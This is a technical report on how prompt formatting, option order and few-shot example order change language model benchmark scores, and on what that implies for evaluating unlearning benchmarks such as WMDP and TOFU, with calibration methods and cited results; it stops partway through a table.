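# How Changes to the Prompt Alter Language Model Test Scores, and What This Means for Testing Unlearning

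## How a model's answer becomes a score, and how unlearning is tested

A language model is a program that continues text. Researchers measure its knowledge with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, and the score is usually the percentage of questions the model gets right. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question, swapping the solved examples that come before it or changing its punctuation can also raise or lower the score, even though the question and its correct answer stay the same. Some benchmarks also contain clues that let a model find the right option without the knowledge being tested. Both problems distort comparisons between models. They are more serious in research on unlearning, the attempt to remove specified knowledge from a trained model, because researchers there treat a low score as evidence that the knowledge is gone.

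### From prompt to score

A multiple-choice test might ask "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?" with the options A. Oxygen, B. Carbon dioxide, C. Nitrogen and D. Argon. The correct answer is C. The tester turns this into a prompt, the text that the model receives. A typical prompt has a line announcing multiple-choice questions on some subject, then the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a longer answer, the software appends one token, runs the model again and repeats. Under greedy decoding, it always appends the most probable token.

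A zero-shot prompt contains only the question to be answered, while a few-shot prompt puts solved examples before it to show the model what kind of answer to give. These examples can also bias the model's probabilities towards particular answers. Contextual calibration is meant to remove this bias, which it estimates from the model's answers to an input with no content.

The tester still has to decide what counts as the model's answer. Letter scoring takes the option letter with the highest probability as the next token and ignores every other token. Text scoring takes the option whose full text the model finds most probable, usually averaged over the tokens. Generation scoring lets the model write an answer, and a person, a matching rule or another model judges it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, write letter scoring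 as

$$\arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \Pr(\ell \mid p; M)$$

and text scoring as

$$\arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|} \log \Pr(a \mid q; M).$$

Here *M* is the model, *p* is the whole prompt, including the options, *q* is the question alone and |*a*| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by |*a*| keeps long options from scoring lower merely because their probabilities are products of more terms. In this version of text scoring, the four options never appear together in the model's input.

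The three methods can give different results for the same question. The numbers below are invented, with "Carbon dioxide" counted as two tokens and every other option as one.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text | Average log probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Oxygen | 0.20 | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| B. Carbon dioxide | 0.08 | 0.045 | −1.55 |
| C. Nitrogen | 0.17 | 0.12 | −2.12 |
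| D. Argon | 0.04 | 0.01 | −4.61 |

Letter scoring gives A, oxygen. Text scoring gives B, carbon dioxide, because although "Carbon" has a probability of only 0.05, "dioxide" follows it with a probability of 0.9, which raises the average. Without averaging, text scoring would give nitrogen. In generation scoring, the four letters have a combined probability of only 0.49. Suppose the word "The" has a probability of 0.45. Greedy decoding then starts with "The" and might produce "The most abundant gas is nitrogen", which any judge would mark correct.

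So the same model, with the same weights, gets the question wrong under two methods and right under the third. Letter scoring takes little compute and needs no judge, which explains much of its popularity, but it records a letter even when the model would have written something else. Generation scoring is closest to how people use these systems, but any mistakes the judge makes affect the scores.

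### Unstable scores, undeserved scores and the 25% line

Suppose the tester now swaps two options, so that nitrogen is A and oxygen is C. If A scored highest earlier only because the model favours the letter A, letter scoring will now mark the answer correct. This swap is a prompt variation, a change to the text given to the model that keeps the question and its correct answer the same. A score that changes under prompt variation depends on something besides knowledge.

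A stable score can also be too high. If a benchmark's writers tended to make the correct option longer and more careful than the wrong ones, a model could do well by always choosing the longest option. Such a pattern is called a dataset artifact. Repeating the test with new formatting will not expose it, because formatting doesn't change which option is longest.

Both faults complicate testers' use of 25% as the score of a model that knows nothing. Picking one of four options at random, each with equal probability, gives 25% on average. Using that figure as the baseline assumes one correct option per question, no relation between the guesses and the answer key, and no clues in the options. A model that always answers A also gets 25% if the key spreads the correct answers evenly over the letters, but 30% if A is correct on 30% of the questions. A solver who can rule out one absurd option on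 every question and guesses among the rest averages 33%.

Sampling noise also affects scores. On 1,300 four-option questions, the standard error of pure guessing is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,300), or 1.2 percentage points, so about 95% of guessers would score between 22.6% and 27.4%. A score far below that range is not good evidence of ignorance either. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the option letters, a model can miss them that reliably only if it retains some ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

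### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, specified knowledge. One motive is privacy, since data protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people request deletion of their personal data. Others are copyright and keeping models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

The cleanest test would compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the material. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) says that the unlearned model's value on each chosen performance measure, divided by that of a model trained on the same data minus the part to be forgotten, should be close to 1. This should hold for the forgotten material, the retained material and general questions. For large language models, this comparison is rarely possible. *Position*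 (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders often cannot get the training data, and that retraining would cost too much even if they could.

Benchmarks therefore use two sets of questions instead. The forget set holds questions that the unlearned model should fail, and the retain set holds questions that it should still answer. The tester gives both sets to the base model (the model before unlearning) and to the unlearned model. Unlearning counts as successful if scores fall on the forget set and change little on the retain set. The retain set is necessary because a model so damaged that it produces only gibberish would also fail the forget set.

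For four-option questions, Liu and colleagues give 25% as the usual approximate target for the forget score. This target is a convention, used because there is no retrained model to compare against, and it may well be wrong. A model that had never read a paper on dangerous viruses could probably still answer some questions about them from its knowledge of ordinary biology.

### WMDP and TOFU

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, collected 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry from academics and technical consultants, at a cost of over $200,000. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Real weapons knowledge would be dangerous to publish, so the questions cover its precursors, neighbours and components. An unlearning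 method should lower accuracy on WMDP while preserving it on general tests, chiefly MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

Li and colleagues use letter scoring with a zero-shot prompt. Because models are sensitive to prompting, they used a standard evaluation tool to keep the prompt fixed. This makes scores comparable between laboratories but does not show how much they would change under another prompt. They also argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help a malicious user, but that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous. To support this, they withheld 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to publish and found that accuracy on them was similar to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a fair sample of the subject,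 but weaker evidence about knowledge in general, because the private questions went through the same scoring procedure.

Three unlearning methods come up repeatedly in this literature:

- RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, disturbs the model's internal activations on hazardous text and holds them in place on harmless text.
- NPO, from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), trains the model to give the answers in the forget data less probability than it did before, treating them as rejected answers with no preferred answer beside them.
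- ELM, from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), trains a concept out of the model while keeping its writing on that subject fluent.

In a typical result, from tests by Liu and colleagues, RMU lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 64.2% to 29.7% on WMDP's biology questions and from 43.1% to 28.1% on its cybersecurity questions. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.9% to 57.5%. Researchers call such forget scores near-random. But with fewer than 1,300 biology questions, 29.7% is still almost four standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must retain some knowledge or be using some clue in the options.

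Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, for the privacy case, and it makes comparison with a retrained model practical. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Since the authors do not exist, a model can contain information about them only if it is fine-tuned (trained further) on these 4,000 pairs. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) and remember the rest. Further questions about real authors and world facts show how far any damage spreads. The ideal comparison is with a "retain model", a second copy of the original model fine-tuned only on the retained authors.

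Most TOFU questions have no options, so the measures differ from WMDP's. One is the overlap between what the model writes and the true answer. Another is the probability of the true answer, adjusted for its length. The measure that decides whether forgetting has worked is the truth ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat{a}\mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|} \text{ over the wrong answers}}{P(\tilde{a}\mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

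The wrong answers *â* are five false variants of the true answer, and *ã* is a paraphrase of the true answer. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording. A low ratio means that the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. They compute the ratio for every forget question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain model, and compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. A high p-value counts as good forgetting, though it means only that the test found no difference.

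The four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried did badly by this standard. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, none reached a p-value of 0.05. Some did on the larger forget sets, but those models had become unusable. Maini and colleagues also describe an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model starts to write wrong answers but the probability of the true answer does not change. Generation scoring would count this as a success, while text scoring might not.

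Much unlearning research relies on these benchmarks and others built like them. Thaker and colleagues reviewed the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public list, the Awesome LLM Unlearning repository, and found that 82% evaluated with forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. The list reflects its curators' choices, as they acknowledge, but later work fits the pattern. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP accuracy to measure how well a model forgets hazardous knowledge and MMLU accuracy to measure what it keeps. Some papers in the survey relied on WMDP alone, although its creators had warned that doing so "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

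### Why the stakes differ

Thaker and colleagues argue that brittle evaluation deserves special concern in unlearning, even if other evaluations of language models may be brittle too, because the consequences are different. An unstable score on a test of ordinary capabilities means that readers should distrust small gaps on a leaderboard, while in a privacy setting it can mean that private information leaks. They add that unlearning can leave a model more sensitive to changes in the prompt than it was before.

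If a capability test's questions are free of artifacts, consistent success under one fair prompt is good evidence that the model has the ability. An unlearning test has to show that the model won't reveal the unlearned knowledge under any prompt users might write, yet it usually uses only one prompt.

A low score alone doesn't show that a model has lost the knowledge being tested. In the method that Liu and colleagues propose, a separate classifier checks each prompt, and when the subject is forbidden, the software corrupts the numerical form of the prompt before the model processes it. The model's weights do not change, so all the knowledge is still there. Yet Zephyr-7B then scores 24.7% on the biology questions and 24.4% on the cybersecurity questions, closer to chance than with RMU. Liu and colleagues say openly that they want to control outputs for users who have no access to the weights,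 and the method may be enough for that purpose.

An unstable score puts models in the wrong order in a capability test, and in an unlearning test it can indicate that knowledge was removed when the model still has it. If the question about the atmosphere had been in a forget set, letter scoring and text scoring would both have counted the answer as forgotten, even though the model would still have answered "nitrogen" to a user who simply asked.

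## Calibrating few-shot prompts

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) measured how much the solved examples in a few-shot prompt bias the answers of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that had popularized few-shot prompting a year earlier. It proposed contextual calibration, a correction that takes little compute. GPT-3 and its scores are now obsolete, but researchers still test the correction on newer models, with mixed results. The bias it targets is directly relevant to unlearning.

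### How far GPT-3's accuracy moved

Much of the evidence comes from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews that the model must label Positive or Negative. The prompt contains a few labelled sentences, then a new one followed by "Sentiment:". As in letter scoring, the model's answer is whichever label word has the higher probability as the next token. Half the test sentences are positive, so a model that ignores them gets about 50%.

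Zhao and colleagues drew ten random sets of four labelled reviews and tested a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters with every order of each set. Reordering the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. With one pair of reviews, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive review came first. The choice of reviews also affected accuracy, though sometimes less than their order did.

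They also wrote the prompt in 15 formats, including questions and answers, conversations and imitation web pages. Some formats did better on average, but accuracy still depended heavily on the examples in all of them. (In small recent models, as Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found, the template around a question typically affects the output scores more than the question does.)

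Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help. Accuracy still varied widely with 16 examples. On DBPedia, which involves sorting texts into 14 topics, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

### Three biases

Zhao and colleagues traced these swings to three biases. One of them, majority label bias, is a preference for the label that appears most often in the prompt. It explains the drop on DBPedia, because a model given one example often repeats that example's label. Models also repeat answers from the prompt when they have to recall a fact. On LAMA, a test made of unfinished statements such as "Obama was born in", the small GPT-3 repeated one of the four answers in its prompt 50.2% of the time, although repeating one was correct only 24.7% of the time.

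Recency bias is a preference for labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh a majority of examples with a different label. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews Negative. On LAMA, the model repeated the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points more often than it should have, and the fourth example's answer 16.1 points more often.

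Common token bias is a model's preference for words that were frequent in its training text. On DBPedia, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the two labels are equally common in the test. Across the 14 labels, how often GPT-3 chose a label had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the word appears on the web.

The word-frequency explanation has held up least well of the three. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) examines cases where newer models gave nearly the same label to every input. In 14 of these cases, one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, but the models favoured the more common word in only seven, no better than chance. The model's preference before it saw any examples predicted which label it would favour in 33 of 45 cases. So models favour certain label words from the start, but word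 frequency does not reliably predict which ones.

Together, the biases tend to shift all of a model's answers in the same direction. With one SST-2 prompt, GPT-3 gave Positive a high probability for both good and bad reviews, so it mislabelled many of the bad ones at the default cut-off of 0.5. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy with the same probabilities, which shows that the model could already tell most of the good reviews from the bad.

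If training against the forget set only shifts the probabilities of the answers, the score on an unlearning test can fall towards chance even though the model still ranks the right answers higher than it would if it had never learned the material. Zhao and colleagues similarly concluded that tests of what a model knows might underestimate its knowledge.

### The correction, step by step

Contextual calibration estimates the shift by running the prompt with nothing in it to classify:

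1. Keep the format and the examples, but put a content-free input such as "N/A" where the real input would go.
2. Record the probability of each label, rescaled so that the labels add up to 1.
3. Run the real input, record its label probabilities in the same way, and divide each by the probability from step 2.
4. Choose the label with the largest result.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to Positive and 0.3 to Negative when the input is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a real review. Without correction, the answer for the review is Positive. Dividing each of the review's probabilities by the matching "N/A" probability gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for Positive and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for Negative, so the corrected answer is Negative. The answer changes because the review made Positive less probable than it was with no review. With two labels, this correction is the same as moving the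 cut-off for Positive from 0.5 to 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues write this as

$$\hat{\mathbf{q}} = \operatorname{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\hat{\mathbf{p}} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \mathbf{W} = \operatorname{diag}(\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \qquad \mathbf{b} = \mathbf{0}.$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ is the list of label probabilities for the real input and $\hat{\mathbf{p}}_{\text{cf}}$ the list for the content-free one. The matrix **W** has the reciprocals of the content-free probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it performs the division. In the example,

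$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/0.7 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/0.3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.86 \\ 1.33 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The softmax turns the results into numbers that add up to 1 without changing which is largest. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs: "N/A", a placeholder for a masked word, and an empty string. For tasks without fixed labels, they corrected only the first token of the answer, over the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

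Zhao and colleagues took the word "calibration" from measuring instruments, and their method resembles setting a scale to zero before weighing something. Elsewhere in machine learning, the word usually means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

### What it gained on GPT-3

These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters), with four examples in the prompt. Each figure is the mean over five random sets of examples, with the standard deviation in brackets.

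| Task | Uncorrected (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics, 4 labels) | 61.0 (10.9) | 85.9 (1.3) |
| CB (does one text imply another, 3 labels) | 45.2 (19.4) | 60.7 (6.7) |
| TREC (types of question, 6 labels) | 60.2 (7.6) | 69.7 (1.4) |
| DBPedia (topics, 14 labels) | 84.6 (5.8) | 86.9 (4.0) |
| RTE (does one text imply another, 2 labels) | 58.7 (11.9) | 60.4 (8.1) |
| SST-2 (film reviews, 2 labels) | 93.6 (3.3) | 94.3 (1.0) |
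| LAMA (factual recall) | 62.0 (2.4) | 61.8 (2.9) |

On AGNews, the correction raised the score by almost 25 points and made it depend very little on which examples were chosen. It did nearly as well as the best possible correction of this form, which Zhao and colleagues worked out using labelled data. The corrected small model scored 71.1%, ten points above the uncorrected large one.

Calibration did little on the other datasets. SST-2 had almost no room for improvement, LAMA scores did not move, and the 1.7-point gain on RTE was too small to be meaningful given standard deviations of 8 and 12 points. With eight examples, the large model lost a fraction of a point on each of the three. Raising the mean also did not always reduce the spread. The small model's average on AGNews rose from 43.3% to 71.1%, but its standard deviation stayed at about 8 points.

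The runs without examples help to separate the biases. In these runs, the correction raised the large model's DBPedia score from 22.0% to 59.7%. A prompt without examples has no majority label or last label, so the gain must come from correcting a bias toward certain label words or one caused by the format.

Correcting a bias can only reveal abilities the model already has. On RTE, where guessing scores about 50%, the correction raised the small model's four-example score from 44.0% to 54.5%, which is still close to guessing.

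### Whether an empty input reveals the bias

The method assumes that a model's bias toward certain answers is the same on "N/A" as on real inputs. If that were so, any meaningless input should give the same correction. On SST-2 with one example, Zhao and colleagues got 66.5% without correction, 69.1% using "the" as the content-free input, 74.2% using "N/A" and 79.4% using "the man." Random keystrokes did about as well as "the man." Every choice helped, and they concluded that many good ones exist. But a ten-point range is large, and a tester with no labelled data can't tell which input is best.

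Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that correcting with "N/A" can introduce a new bias. On three sentiment datasets, it made GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, slightly more inclined towards Positive. The model probably treats "N/A" as mildly negative, so dividing by the label probabilities it gives for "N/A" overcorrects. A longer string of "N/A" made the bias worse, while random English words did not cause it.

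Fei and colleagues also found a bias that comes from the vocabulary of the task, so testing with an empty input cannot detect it. In their example, a model that classifies patients as sick or healthy from medical notes leans towards "sick" on almost any note, because medical language mostly appears in texts about sick people. When they gave GPT-J random English words and asked whether they were hateful or neutral, it favoured neither label. With random words from a dataset of tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. About half the tweets in that dataset are hateful, so random words from it should not have favoured either label.

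Tasks with two texts cause a different failure. In QNLI, the model reads a question and a sentence and decides whether the sentence contains the answer. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Batch Calibration* that replacing both with "N/A" makes them identical, which the model tends to treat as a match. The correction then wrongly penalises "yes" on real pairs. It lowered the QNLI accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%.

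### Estimating the bias from real text

Both groups kept the idea of subtracting a measured bias and changed the way of measuring it. The domain-context calibration of Fei and colleagues replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own unlabelled texts:

$$\bar{P}(y\mid C)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}P(y\mid \text{random text}_j, C), \qquad \hat{y}=\arg\max_{y}\frac{P(y\mid x,C)}{\bar{P}(y\mid C)}$$

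Here *y* is a label, *x* the real input and *C* the examples in the prompt. Each random text is as long as an average input, and the method averages over *M* = 20 such texts. Jumbled words have no clear meaning but keep the vocabulary that causes the problem.

On three datasets of tweets (hate, irony and offensive language), the large GPT-3 with eight examples had a macro-F1 score of 47.4 uncorrected, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with domain-context calibration. Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, so a model that overuses one label scores lower. Domain-context calibration also gave the highest score for text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). It raised the score from 58.5 to 71.9, while contextual calibration lowered it to 57.3.

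Batch calibration uses no artificial input at all. It takes a batch of real test inputs, averages the log probability of each label over the batch and subtracts that average:

$$\hat{y}_i=\arg\max_{y}\Big[\log P(y\mid x_i,C)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P(y\mid x_j,C)\Big]$$

Suppose four reviews get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.55 for Positive. Uncorrected, all four come out as Positive. Subtracting the averages moves the cut-off to about 0.74, so the last two become Negative. The method needs no labels, and Zhou and colleagues found that about ten inputs were enough for a good estimate. Their results on PaLM 2, with one example per label in the prompt, were:

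| Accuracy (%) | PaLM 2-S, QNLI | PaLM 2-S, mean of 13 tasks | PaLM 2-L, QNLI | PaLM 2-L, mean of 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 81.2 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 75.2 |
| Contextual calibration | 56.9 | 62.4 | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Domain-context calibration | 65.6 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 76.9 |
| Batch calibration | 82.5 | 74.4 | 87.9 | 81.1 |

Contextual calibration hurt the smaller model on QNLI but helped the larger one, so it is hard to predict when the method will fail. Twelve of the 13 tasks involve more than one text, and content-free inputs do worst on such tasks, so the results may overstate batch calibration's advantage. Batch calibration also lowered scores on some of these tasks, including PaLM 2-L's score on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, which fell from 82.6% to 79.6%.

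Batch calibration assumes that the batch contains a fair mixture of labels. If all four reviews in the example really were positive, the correction would make two of the four right answers wrong. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) avoids this by computing the averages on about 100 questions in which each answer is correct equally often. The method therefore needs an answer key for those questions.

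### Evidence from newer models

Bhatt and Ivanova also provide the clearest evidence on instruction tuning. They compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, one with instruction tuning and one with only the initial training on text. Each prompt had two examples. The table gives each version's accuracy and the change, in points, under each correction.

| Questions | Text training only | Contextual | Batch | Instruction-tuned | Contextual | Batch |
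|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, yes/no | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | 86.6 | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Properties of things, yes/no | 79.0 | +6.9 | +8.5 | 86.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Does one text imply another, 3 labels | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | 53.4 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| MMLU social science, 4 options | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | 72.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

On all ten question sets, the instruction-tuned version never gained more than 5.2 points from either correction, and it often gained nothing. Instruction tuning seems to have already removed most of the bias that the corrections target. Bhatt and Ivanova saw the same trend in the 12 models they tested, with instruction-tuned and larger versions usually spreading their answers more evenly.

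The MMLU result matters for unlearning because WMDP has the same four-option form. Contextual calibration lowered the score of the version without instruction tuning by 9.5 to 14 points on each of the four MMLU subject groups. It also made the answers much less evenly spread over the letters, creating a bias where there had been hardly any. On social science, the distance from an even spread rose from 0.04 to 0.39, where 0.75 would mean the same letter every time. A tester who routinely applied contextual calibration to a benchmark like WMDP could lower a model's score by ten points without any unlearning.

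The order and choice of examples still affect newer models, but much less than in the worst GPT-3 cases. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, from half a billion parameters up to GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 family, using ten sets of examples in ten orders for each task. The average standard deviation in scores was 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the set changed. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2 points puts the best and worst of ten orders about 6 points apart.

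Part of the apparent progress since 2021 comes from longer prompts. On AGNews with eight examples, the newer models had standard deviations of 2.7 points across example orders and 2.8 across choices of examples. The large GPT-3 already had a standard deviation of 2.6 points with eight examples, compared with 10.9 with four.

Many individual answers can also change while the average score stays stable. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten commercial and open models to rate film reviews on a five-point scale, with 25 examples in four different orders. The share of reviews whose rating changed in at least one order ranged from 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 33% for Llama 4 Maverick, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both at 18%. Moving the examples to after the review lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by up to 26 points.

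These percentages may overstate how unstable the ratings are, because "negative" and "very negative" are close in meaning and three reorderings give each rating three chances to change. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, so the figures may not hold for a model that works through a question before answering. Reversing the numbering of the scale, so that 1 meant very positive, also changed some ratings. Contextual calibration did not reduce these changes in follow-up tests, which used the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B as the default model.

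On present evidence, current instruction-tuned models gain little from routine contextual calibration. The later methods are safer but limited, since they all need a fixed list of labels, which rules out most open-ended questions, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) notes. In the tests on Llama 3.1 8B in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the later methods generally beat contextual calibration on short labels but struggled with labels several tokens long. Some systems also pick new examples for every question, which changes the bias each time. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that re-estimating the bias for each question could require a prohibitive amount of computation.

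Instruction tuning does not always prevent severe bias, however. Guo and Yuan gave five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters prompts with two possible labels, ranging from natural pairs such as "positive" and "negative" to arbitrary ones such as "wet" and "dry". With eight examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave almost every input the same label on 13 of the 18 pairs whose results they could read. Even with "positive" and "negative", it called 91% of film reviews positive. This is startling because GPT-3 scored above 93% on the task five years earlier. Their fixed template may be partly responsible, and the result needs replication before anyone generalises from it.

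Their attempts to repair such failures are more useful here. A model that always predicts the same label scores 50%, or chance, on a balanced two-label test. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of 45 such cases. Batch calibration evened out the predicted labels in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the label probabilities contained no information about the input once the shift toward one label was removed.

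A tester could run the same check on an unlearned model that scores near chance. If accuracy returns when the tester removes the shift, the model still had the knowledge; otherwise, the test has ruled out only this one way of hiding it. The tester would have to estimate the shift on the unlearned model itself, because corrections rarely carry over. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied one model's correction to another from the same family, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one case in ten, and moving corrections between prompt formats worked no more often.

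## Changing the order of the options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can bias a model's answer, much as the order of solved examples does. If a model tends to pick the letter A, or whichever option comes first, its score depends partly on where the benchmark's writers put the right answers. Two papers from August and September 2023 established this selection bias. One measured how much the order could change a score, and the other worked out what the bias consists of and how to correct it with little computation.

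### The best and the worst order

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older and weaker OpenAI model, on five benchmarks. These were CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge and has five options per question; three subjects from MMLU, with four options; and a set of logical deduction puzzles, with three.

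They used the answer key to find the order of each question that helped the model most and the order that hurt it most. A question therefore counts towards the best score if some order leads the model to the right option, and towards the worst score only if no order leads it away. These are the accuracies without solved examples in the prompt:

| Benchmark | GPT-4, usual order | Worst | Best | InstructGPT, usual order | Worst | Best |
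|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 84.3 | 71.7 | 94.6 | 72.3 | 48.3 | 91.4 |
| Logical deduction | 92.3 | 84.2 | 97.3 | 64.0 | 24.6 | 98.7 |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0 | 27.0 | 80.0 | 33.0 | 2.0 | 72.0 |
| High school chemistry | 71.9 | 48.3 | 90.1 | 44.8 | 16.3 | 82.8 |
| Professional law | 66.1 | 53.4 | 78.2 | 48.6 | 23.7 | 74.3 |

On the logic puzzles, the gap between the best and worst accuracy was 13 points for GPT-4 and 74 for InstructGPT. The abstract of the August 2023 preprint gives the range as roughly 13 to 75 points, but some of its results with solved examples in the prompt fall outside it. With one example, InstructGPT's accuracy ran from 16.0% to 97.0%.

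These gaps are much larger than the margin of error of an ordinary test because they compare the best and worst order for every question. A model that always answers A would score 100% with the best orders and 0% with the worst, but on 100 four-option questions in random order it would score about 25%, with a standard error of 4.3 points. On abstract algebra, which has 100 questions, GPT-4's gap of 53 points means that the order determined whether it answered 53 of them correctly. If a tester shuffled the options for each question independently, the standard deviation of the total score would be at most √53 × 0.5, or 3.6 points. That variation is large enough to matter when two models have similar scores, but it is much smaller than the 53-point gap.

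GPT-4 scored 57% in algebra with the options in their usual order, but it got only 27% of the questions right in every order tested. The gap between these two figures shows how many of a model's correct answers depend on a favourable order.

Even the order of the wrong options can matter. In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the correct option last and swapped only the first two options. They used about 300 questions from each of four datasets: two of Chinese exam questions, one of school science and one of simple mathematics. On all four datasets, the swap significantly changed how often GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, chose each option. GPT-4's choices shifted significantly only on the two Chinese datasets, where its accuracy was about 63%, compared with 93.5% on school science.

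### Hesitation between the top options

That contrast fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's conjecture that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options and also favors certain places in the list. A model that is sure of the answer picks it wherever it appears, but when it rates two options about equally, even a weak preference for one place can decide between them.

They had no access to the models' probabilities, so their evidence for the hesitation is indirect. The gap between best and worst was larger on benchmarks where the models made more errors. More than 60% of the questions on which order changed GPT-4's answer also changed InstructGPT's, and many of these questions had two options close in meaning. For example, one question was what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and its options included both "overpriced" and "expensive". The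 models also answered that more than one option could well be right for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. This figure means little without the corresponding one for questions that order did not affect, since a model might agree almost every time that several options are plausible.

To study the effect of position, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked each model to rank the options, then deleted all but its top two and left those in their original order. GPT-4's accuracy on CommonsenseQA barely changed, from 84.3% to 84.2%, although its top two included the right answer 95.1% of the time. Most of its errors therefore came from choosing the wrong one of the two. This doesn't show that position caused those errors, because the model could have preferred the wrong option regardless of where it appeared.

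Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested this more directly by moving the model's top choices. Order had more influence when these options were far apart, typically first and last, and less when they were next to each other. Separating them was enough to reproduce between 20% and 72% of the gap between the best and worst scores.

They also tried two remedies. Taking a majority vote over ten random orders raised InstructGPT's accuracy by 1 to 8 points and GPT-4's by at most 2, but it required running each question ten times. Asking for an explanation before the answer made InstructGPT worse on every benchmark and had mixed effects on GPT-4, which gained 5.3 points in chemistry and lost 3.1 on CommonsenseQA.

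### Letter or place

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studied whether 20 models favored options for their position or their letter, a question the first paper had left open. The second option in an ordinary prompt is always B, so a model that chooses it too often could have position bias, a preference for the second position, or token bias, a preference for the letter B.

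They first showed how large the effect is by moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter, once for each of the four letters. The last column, added for this report, gives the mean across the four placements.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Mean of the four |
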